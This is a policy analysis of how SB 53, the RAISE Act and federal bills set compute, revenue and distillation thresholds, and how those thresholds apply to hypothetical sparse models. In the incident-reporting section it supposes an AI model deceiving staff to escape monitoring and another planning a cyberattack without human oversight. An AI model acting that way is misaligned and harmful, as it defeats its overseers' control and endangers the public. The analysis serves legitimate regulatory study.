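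The export control's note on model-generated data added the teacher's training operations to the student's count. New York's clause instead depended only on whether the teacher was a frontier model and how much the student's final run cost. The bill as introduced had no cost test, so it would have covered a distilled model that someone made for a few thousand dollars.

The distillation clause was narrow. It defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A student that learned a good deal from C but remained clearly weaker might not qualify. The teacher also had to meet the main test of 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a model distilled only from A was outside the definition.

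The words "larger" and "smaller" are ambiguous for sparse models, and the act didn't define them. Suppose A's teacher is a dense model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A has twice as many total parameters as its teacher (a trillion) but a tenth as many active parameters (50 billion). Size most naturally means total parameters, and on that reading the clause would not have covered A. But distillation is usually meant to produce a model with similar abilities that takes less computation to run, and by that measure A is much smaller than its teacher. The clause is the only place in the New York text where counting total parameters would have helped the developer of a sparse model.

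Even a distilled A created duties only if its developer had spent more than $100 million on frontier models. C's developer had already spent $245 million, so it would have had to write a safety protocol for an in-house distilled A. A startup that distilled A from C's answers over the internet would have spent $10 million and had no duties until it had trained about ten such models. As an exception, if C's developer sold all its rights in A, the buyer became the large developer regardless of its own spending.

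The clause thus covered small models from developers that spent heavily, but not an outsider's cheap copy of a frontier model, which seems to be the case that worries people most. It was still the only provision in either bill that could cover a sparse model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

Whether a model met the $5 million threshold would have depended on GPU rental prices, which have no bearing on how dangerous the model is. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss, a sparse model with 120 billion total and about 5 billion active parameters, took 2.1 million H100-hours. If OpenAI had distilled it from a frontier model within the meaning of the act, the clause would have applied at any price above $2.38 an hour. H100 rental prices rose by about 40 percent between October 2025 and spring 2026, reaching $2.35 an hour according to Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates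 Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*. At that price, gpt-oss would cost $4.94 million, just under the threshold. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase to demand from AI coding tools, open models and newly funded AI companies.

### Why New York dropped both tests

Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. It removed the dollar threshold and the distillation clause together, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes, and put a revenue test in place of the spending test for large developers. (Cooley also attributes to the original law a requirement that the developer spend more than $5 million on a single model. That condition was in the bill as introduced, but legislators had removed it before passage.)

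The act as signed was to take effect ninety days after becoming law, which was March 19, counting from Hochul's signature on December 19. The cost and distillation tests may therefore technically have been in effect for about a week before the amendment postponed the whole act to January 2027.

Hochul's stated reasons were general. In her approval memo, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). In the same memo, she called the agreed changes "clarifications" (reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), though they replaced nearly the whole text. She also wanted New York and California to share a "unified benchmark" (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety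 bill*, 2025).

None of these reasons is specific to distilled models. The distillation clause most likely disappeared because California's law had no similar clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. The sponsors then negotiated to restore particular provisions, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but they did not recover the distillation clause. The complaint about specificity would have been fair against the cost test, since a developer could have chosen from many prices.

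City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the test based on computing cost among the sponsors' losses and reports that it would have covered AI developers with large investments but little revenue, as well as companies in countries like China. The claim about low-revenue developers is right, because a startup that spent $245 million training C would have been a large developer under that test before it sold anything. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* likewise says the spending threshold would have captured a different and potentially broader set of companies.

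The published figures make the claim about China doubtful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most expensive Chinese model with a known token count, would have cost about $16 million to train at DeepSeek's earlier price. Its training would reach $100 million only if 10^18 operations cost more than $10, which is over twice their cost at Amazon's price for an H100. A Chinese company could still have qualified with a much larger model, or with a long series of models distilled from American ones. But the published Chinese models are sparse and cheap to train, and a $100 million test leaves out models of that kind.

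## What changes when the law looks at the developer's revenue instead?

The revenue test affects how many duties a developer has, but it can't bring a sparse model under the law, because it applies only to developers that already meet the 10^26 test. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

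The revenue test also doesn't settle whether idle experts count toward the compute threshold. A $100 million cost test would have excluded model A even if a court counted every expert, because A cost less than that to train. But the revenue test would not exempt a company with $10 billion in sales that trained A. That company would have all the heavier duties if total parameters count, and none of them if only active parameters do.

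### Which duties fall on which developers

The two state laws assign nearly the same duties. The table follows the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the amendment published by the New York State Senate.

| Duty | Who has it | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Publish a basic transparency report | Every frontier developer | Each new or substantially modified frontier model it deploys |
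| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | The same models |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Its frontier models |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Its frontier models |
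| Protect whistleblowers (California only) | Every frontier developer | Any of its foundation models |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel (California only) | Large frontier developers | Any of their foundation models |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs (New York only) | Large frontier developers | The company, if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York |

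A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In the framework, the company explains how it assesses and reduces such risks, secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The basic transparency report lists the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but it doesn't cover risk.

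Some summaries assign these duties to the wrong group. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists risk assessments as part of every frontier developer's report, but the statute requires them only from large frontier developers. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers, but the statute requires it of every frontier developer.

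Both states reserve their civil penalties for large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under either statute. Davis Polk (2026) notes that New York's law has this gap for false statements about catastrophic risk. Under California's whistleblower rules, however, an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size, ask for an injunction and recover attorney's fees.

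### A large developer's second, smaller model

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue has trained model C and now releases model A. The company is a large frontier developer because of C, but A is not a frontier model if only active parameters count.

The company's framework only has to cover its frontier models, so the company can leave A out. If it includes A, it may be making an enforceable promise, because the attorney general can seek a penalty when a large frontier developer breaks its own framework. But the company could reasonably argue that the passages on A are not part of the framework, because both statutes define a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and define those risks as coming from a frontier model.

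A doesn't need a transparency report either, even if it was trained on C's answers, because neither state currently has a rule on distillation. The result would probably be different if the company made its small model by deleting most of C's experts and training the rest further. The count for a modified model includes the original training run, so the reduced model would start at 1.44 × 10^26 operations no matter how few parameters it had left.

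The duty to report incidents also covers only frontier models. If A deceives the company's staff to escape monitoring, the company doesn't have to tell either state. California encourages developers to report incidents involving their other foundation models, but New York's act doesn't. The company may still have to report an incident that involves both models. If C plans a cyberattack without human oversight and delegates the steps to copies of A, C has materially contributed to the harm. If the damage exceeds $1 billion, the company must report the incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours.

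Only California's whistleblower rules cover A. They are in the state's Labor Code and have their own definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, which refer to a "foundation model" instead of a "frontier model". An employee whose job is to manage such risks can therefore warn the attorney general that A poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the company may not retaliate. The difference in wording seems deliberate. In a hearing transcript published by the news outlet CalMatters, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called whistleblower protection the exception to the compute limit and said it also applied to smaller models. The protection doesn't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, or employees who do unrelated work.

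New York's act has no whistleblower rules. Because of C, the company must submit a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contacts, and releasing A doesn't require another one. The act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If the company kept C out of the state and sold only A there, it would have no duties under the act.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 apparently covered more models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill, lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Without that change, a large developer would probably have needed a transparency report for A too.

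### A rich developer below the threshold

Suppose instead that a company earns $100 billion a year and has trained only A and B. If B stays below the threshold, the company is not a frontier developer and has none of the duties in the table. Each model's operations are counted separately, so the company could train another model with as many operations as B and still have none of these duties. SB 53's whistleblower rules don't protect its employees, who are covered only by California's general law for people who report legal violations.

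The company could also build its products on someone else's model C. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that firms that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

The statutes combine revenue across a corporate group but assess training separately for each company. A subsidiary with no sales that trains model C is a large frontier developer once the group's revenue exceeds $500 million, so a company can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its training into a separate firm. But a sister company that trains only model A is not a frontier developer, so its employees lack the whistleblower protection they would have had if one company had trained both models.

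Two firms might also share the training of one model, with one pretraining B and its partner adding enough reinforcement learning to take the total past 10^26 operations. The finished model would be a frontier model, but neither firm would have passed the threshold itself. New York could treat them as one developer, because its definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". That would be harder in California, because SB 53 doesn't define "person".

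### A low-revenue developer above the threshold

If a startup with no sales trains C, it has only the basic duties. It doesn't need a framework or assessments of catastrophic risk, although C is just as capable as it would be if a larger company had trained it. New York's law would exempt an accredited university in the state even from the basic duties, to the extent that it trained C for academic research.

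Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a young AI company with low sales can raise billions of dollars and remain in the lower tier. That fits poorly with the statute's aim that the upper tier should cover "well-resourced" frontier developers, which the California Department of Technology repeats in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a page on its yearly review of the definitions.

The heavier duties can also start late, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If the startup begins selling C in January 2027 and passes $500 million in revenue in March, it stays in the lower tier until January 2028. If a company that had $10 billion in revenue in 2026 buys the startup in April, the startup probably moves to the higher tier at once, because the buyer becomes an affiliate and its 2026 revenue counts.

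### Before a training run ends

Both states' definitions include the words "initiated the training of" and "intends to use", so they cover a developer from the first day of a run that it expects to pass the threshold. A plan alone isn't enough, whereas the proposed federal reporting rule would have applied up to six months before a run. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a frontier developer less precisely, as someone who "plans to train" a frontier model.

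Suppose a large company begins training C on 80 trillion tokens. California's whistleblower rules apply immediately. The company also needs a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. If any of the training takes place in New York, the company must have a disclosure statement on file there. The transparency report isn't due until the company deploys the model.

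The drafting is flawed, though, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. C doesn't pass that number until about 56 trillion tokens, so the company could argue that it has no frontier model for a framework to cover until then. That argument should fail, because it would leave the words "initiated" and "intends" with almost no effect.

If the company stops after 50 trillion tokens, it has used 9 × 10^25 operations. The finished model is not a frontier model, so it needs no transparency report. The company also stops being a frontier developer, unless it has another frontier model or still intends to take this one past the threshold. If it plans a further 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total will be 1.05 × 10^26 and the company remains a frontier developer. It could release the current version without a report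 and publish one only when it deploys the later version.

Neither statute penalizes a developer for an honest forecast that turns out wrong. A large company that published no framework during the training run and then stopped the run early is a harder case. The company would argue that no frontier model existed, and the state would argue that the company had intended to train one. To prove that intent, the state would probably need the company's compute budget or chip reservations.

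The forecast can also be too low. If B's developer expects 7.2 × 10^25 operations and later decides to continue past 10^26, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision, before the total reaches the threshold. The RAISE Act as signed, in the text from the New York State Senate, instead covered a developer that "has trained" a frontier model, so a company training its first one would have had no duties until it finished.

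### Why legislators added a revenue test, and the objection to it

California's legislators wanted to spare small companies. SB 53's findings refer to alerting the public to risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue test first entered the bill at $100 million, to avoid overburdening startups, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators later raised it to $500 million but kept basic duties for every frontier developer. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models.

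The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with capable models. They also quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The report cautions against generic thresholds based on company size, which can miss small developers of risky models and catch large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. But it accepts a revenue threshold where the aim is to protect startups. LawAI preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level ones.

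SB 53 avoids catching large firms that only experiment, because a bank or retailer has no duties unless it trains a model above 10^26 operations. DeepSeek is a weak example to use against the revenue test, because its published models are below the compute threshold and would stay outside the law even if the revenue test were removed. Singer and Phillips-Robins make the more relevant criticism that models below the threshold can still be risky. They cite US government tests in which DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than comparable American ones.

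The objection is stronger for the startup that trains C. C may be as dangerous there as it would be at a large company, yet the startup doesn't have to assess catastrophic risks. SB 53's findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose such risks in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers, not particular models. For sparse models, the clear advantage is that such a law could cover everything C's developer releases, including A, though it would do nothing about a small company with a dangerous model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use company size to decide which duties apply but limit most of those duties to particular models, so they don't apply to A even when a large developer releases it.

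A federal bill from Representative Lori Trahan would measure a developer's resources more directly by counting AI spending as well as revenue. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. That could include a startup that spends heavily but has modest sales. However, the bill keeps the 10^26 test, so it still would not cover A.

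### Models A, B and C under the four laws

The table below assumes that each model is its developer's only one, has unpublished weights, and was trained without a teacher model. It uses the basic operation counts and DeepSeek's price for computing. "Full" means all the duties in the law, and "basic" means only those that apply to every frontier developer. Each cell shows the result if only active parameters count, followed in parentheses by the result if every expert counts. C's results are the same either way.

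If the developer of A had also trained C, California's whistleblower rules would cover A too. If recomputation and generated text took B past 10^26 operations, B would have the same results as C in the three state columns under a literal reading of the state laws.

| Model | Developer's annual revenue | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | RAISE Act as signed | Model-weight control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
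| A | Above $500 million | None (full) | None (full) | None (none) | No export license (license) |
| A | Below $500 million | None (basic) | None (basic) | None (none) | No export license (license) |
| B | Above $500 million | None (full) | None (full) | None (full) | No export license (license) |
| B | Below $500 million | None (basic) | None (basic) | None (full) | No export license (license) |
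| C | Above $500 million | Full | Full | Full | License |
| C | Below $500 million | Basic | Basic | Full | License |

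## Who can change the definitions, and what has been proposed in their place?

In California and New York, changing the 10^26 figure requires legislation. The federal texts allowed the Commerce Department to lower or replace it. Several alternatives would bring model A under the law: an operation threshold about a twentieth as high, a rule that counts unused experts, a suitable test of capability, or duties that apply to everything a large developer makes. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill with the clearest coverage test, would adopt none of these.

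### Who may revise each number

| Text | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | The Commerce Department, by setting its own technical conditions |
| Proposed reporting rule | The Commerce Department, by amending the rule |
| Model-weight control | The Commerce Department, which removed it in November 2026 |
| SB 53 | The California Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
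| RAISE Act as amended | The New York legislature |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025, not enacted) | Congress, including by approving a definition that the Energy Secretary proposes |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version, not enacted) | Congress, or the Commerce Department if it raises the number |

An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and instead required the Department of Technology to advise them every year. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, the day New York's law takes effect. The department must advise on whether and how to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of frontier developer. It could propose a different number, a sentence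 on unused experts, or a test that doesn't use operations, but the definitions won't change unless the Legislature acts.

SB 53 requires the department to consider whether a developer could apply a definition before training starts, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders could verify the result. A developer can forecast an operation count, but outsiders often can't check it, as the mistaken estimates for Claude models showed. The department will also get little evidence about models like A from the state's own reporting system, because incident reports about them are voluntary.

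New York's legislature also wrote the 10^26-operation threshold into the statute, and it rewrote that definition once, in March 2026. New York doesn't have to follow if California changes its definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law, so a change in one state could leave developers with several definitions to check.

The federal approach was more flexible. The order's 10^26 figure applied only until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, and the department wrote in the Federal Register that it expected to update them as technology advanced. The department could have responded to efficient sparse models without waiting for Congress, but it lost that flexibility when a new president revoked the order.

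LawAI describes a middle option, in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency maintains a more technical one. The 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have given the agency less freedom. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress had to approve it by joint resolution. Passing a joint resolution is only slightly easier than passing an ordinary law.

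*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from the working group that preceded SB 53, advised lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric itself when necessary, not only changing the number. Under California's yearly review, the department can recommend such a replacement but cannot make it.

### A lower operation threshold

The easiest change to draft is a lower threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, an article from a libertarian think tank, warns that a fixed threshold will miss capable new models trained with less computing, while still flagging older, inefficient ones. It puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at 16 months. If the threshold halved every 16 months, it would fall from 10^26 to model A's 6 × 10^24 in about five and a half years. If it halved every eight months, the doubling time MIRI cited in 2024, it would take less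 than three years.

The table applies four possible thresholds to the invented models and to the nine sparse models with published figures, counting only active parameters.

| Threshold | Invented models above it | Published sparse models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | C | None |
| 10^25 | B and C | 1 of 9 |
| 5 × 10^24 | A, B and C | 5 of 9 |
| 10^24 | A, B and C | 9 of 9 |

The second row is the European Union's threshold, which would still not cover A. Adopting it in the US would cover Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth but none of the four Chinese models most like A, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close enough that its later training might push it over the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in American bills to Biden's executive order.

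A threshold low enough to cover A would also cover many weaker models. A threshold of 5 × 10^24, for instance, would cover the original GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 scores higher on common tests. It would also apply to much smaller companies, since 5 × 10^24 operations cost about $8.5 million at DeepSeek's cost per operation.

Supporters of a lower number can answer that both states reserve the heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, and that the basic transparency report is short. False alarms also matter less if computing is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler see it, because a closer look at the model follows. But SB 53 has no such second step for deciding coverage, so if legislators changed only the number, every developer above it would have duties, however weak its model.

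### A written rule for counting

In 2024, SIIA and CCIA asked the Commerce Department for clearer guidance on measuring computing, and the European Commission has since published an annex on measuring it. A state legislature could settle the main question about sparse models by specifying in one sentence that an expert adds no operations for a token it does not process.

That sentence would keep A below the threshold, and a sentence requiring developers to count every expert would put it above. A compromise is possible too. If developers used the geometric mean of active and total parameters, which is the square root of their product, A would count as a model with about 224 billion parameters:

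6 × (2.24 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

Under the compromise, A would stay below 10^26, while B would rise to 3.2 × 10^26. The threshold would therefore cover B, the larger model, but still not A, which is the hardest to catch.

Any formula that includes idle experts replaces a measurement of the operations the chips performed with a guess about what the extra parameters are worth, which depends on the model's design. A developer could also respond to the formula by building a model with fewer parameters that uses each one several times per token. An agency could revise the formula as designs change, but in California the Legislature would first have to give an agency that power.

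The case for a plain rule on operations performed is much stronger, because it would confirm the natural reading of the statutes and be very easy to apply. A rule that also covered recomputation and generated text would most help developers close to the threshold, such as the developer of model B, where those two items determine whether the model crosses it.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability test would cover A if A had the capabilities that worry lawmakers, whatever its operation count. Biden's order included such a test in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, and the Trump administration's voluntary program uses a classified benchmark. An early draft of SB 1047 also included a version of the test, and Mowshowitz regretted its removal.

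A law that relied only on capability couldn't require developers to secure a model's weights from the first day of training, because a model can't be tested before it exists. A classified benchmark makes planning even harder. Test results also depend on how the tester runs the model, since many models do better with software tools or more time to work through a problem. A developer that stands to lose from a high score has little reason to look for the best one.

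Combining the two kinds of test partly addresses this. A low operation threshold could determine who has to test a model, and the results could determine which duties apply. For A to be tested, the threshold would have to be below 6 × 10^24 operations. A developer could still predict from its training plan whether it would have to test a model, but not whether the model would pass.

According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the working group thought training compute might be the "most attractive option" for a threshold, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. The group also saw promise in thresholds based on risk evaluations, despite their practical problems. SB 53 combines compute with a revenue test, but revenue does not measure what a model can do.

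### Research spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies, which could cover A whenever such a company released it, without anyone counting operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, includes numbers that make their idea easier to assess.

The bill's large tier begins at $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Another tier, for "very large" frontier developers, covers those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, affiliates included. These developers would have to hire a government-licensed organization to assess their safety practices. Development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company's accounts classify it.

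The bill would test both figures on the first day of every month. That would shorten the delay in the state laws, which use revenue from the previous calendar year. A company's total spending is also harder to shrink than one model's operation count, because it includes abandoned runs and experiments.

But a startup that made a distilled copy of a frontier model for $10 million would fall far below a billion-dollar spending threshold. The copy may be just as dangerous as the original, yet its maker would have no duties under the law. The working group's warning that company-level thresholds can miss important developers applies here. A defender of the spending test might reply that large developers usually reach new abilities first, so the law would at least cover the original model and its maker. This is a good argument for regulating the leading developers, but it doesn't address the risk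 from the copy.

A threshold based on spending would also create new disputes over counting. A company that uses the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions would have to decide how much of their cost is "attributable" to development. But the question of whether to count idle experts would disappear, because developers don't pay for operations that aren't performed.

### Pretraining loss

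OpenAI and Anthropic both discussed pretraining loss as a measure of progress in late 2026. Anthropic did so in the article that disclosed its low operation counts. Loss measures how much probability a model gave to the words that actually came next in a text:

loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum of ln(probability given to each correct token)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08. At one in six, the loss would be about 1.79. Lower loss means better prediction, so a law based on this measure would cover models whose loss is below a set value.

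The measure suits sparse models because it doesn't depend on how the model is built, so nobody has to choose between active and total parameters. If A's idle experts improve its predictions, its loss will be lower.

Even so, A might not be covered. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study of scaling found that loss fell roughly in proportion to operations raised to the power −0.05. By that relation, a dense model trained with 10^26 operations would have a loss about 13 percent lower than one trained with 6 × 10^24. If A predicted text as well as a dense model trained with three times as many operations, its loss would be only about 5 percent lower than that of the dense model trained with 6 × 10^24. A legal limit set to match a dense model trained with 10^26 operations would therefore cover A only if A's design and data together were equivalent to a roughly 17-fold increase in operations.

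The same relation makes the limit sensitive to small errors. Doubling the operations lowers the loss by only about 3 percent, so an ordinary difference in test texts could change the measured loss as much as doubling the operations would. Developers would need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. They would also need to account for differences in how their models divide text into tokens, for instance by measuring loss per character.

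A more serious objection is that pretraining loss misses whatever a model learns afterward, as Anthropic's figures for three Claude Sonnet models showed. A regulator could reply that loss is useful as an early warning, since a developer can track it during pretraining and test the finished model later. That seems right, but loss could then replace the operation count only as a first filter, and the regulator would also need a capability test to find models whose abilities came mainly from reinforcement learning.

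### What the three federal bills cover

As of December 2026, none of the three main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI is law. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Under that draft, a startup with no sales could have trained model C without any duties. The July version moved the revenue condition to the higher tiers. Its main test is whether a foundation model was trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other substantial modification". Like the state laws, it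 specifies which stages of training count but has no rule on idle experts, recomputation or multiply-accumulates. Model A would fall outside the bill on the natural reading.

The bill covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but unlike the state laws, it omits the phrase "intends to use". A company halfway through its first large run could therefore argue, more strongly than in California, that it has no frontier model yet.

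The other problem is that the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Releasing weights takes no training. But a developer could continue pretraining a model on trillions more tokens, deploy it as before, and argue that the extra operations don't count. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for these modifications, which could resolve the ambiguity.

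The department's new under secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, and would have to consider at least every two years whether to do so, but could not lower it. Yet the bill also requires the under secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. If the under secretary concluded that A was dangerous, the only remedy under the bill would be to ask Congress for a new definition. The emergency orders described in the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan apply only to frontier models, so the department couldn't use one against A.

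The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), calls the July version of the FRONTIER Act "risk-based", though its requirements increase with the size of the developer. That version would have displaced much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three current proposals, including the revised FRONTIER Act, overrides stronger state laws. Their comparison focuses on what regulators could do and does not give the coverage test for any of the three.

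The MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". That suggests a concern with capability but doesn't define which models are covered. If the bill uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, A's developer would need no approval, however dangerous A was. Under a capability test, the same developer might need a license for a model that cost $10 million to train.

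As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. That would solve much of the timing problem with capability tests, at least for companies the act already covers. The act would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models".

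Training operations are an obvious input to limit, and limiting them could raise the counting question again. Suppose the center allowed a company no more than 6 × 10^24 operations for its next model. A dense model with a trillion parameters would reach that limit after a trillion training tokens. Model A, with the same number of parameters, could train on 20 trillion tokens if only active parameters counted. Unless the center specified how to count operations, or limited capabilities as well, a company could comply by making its next model sparser.
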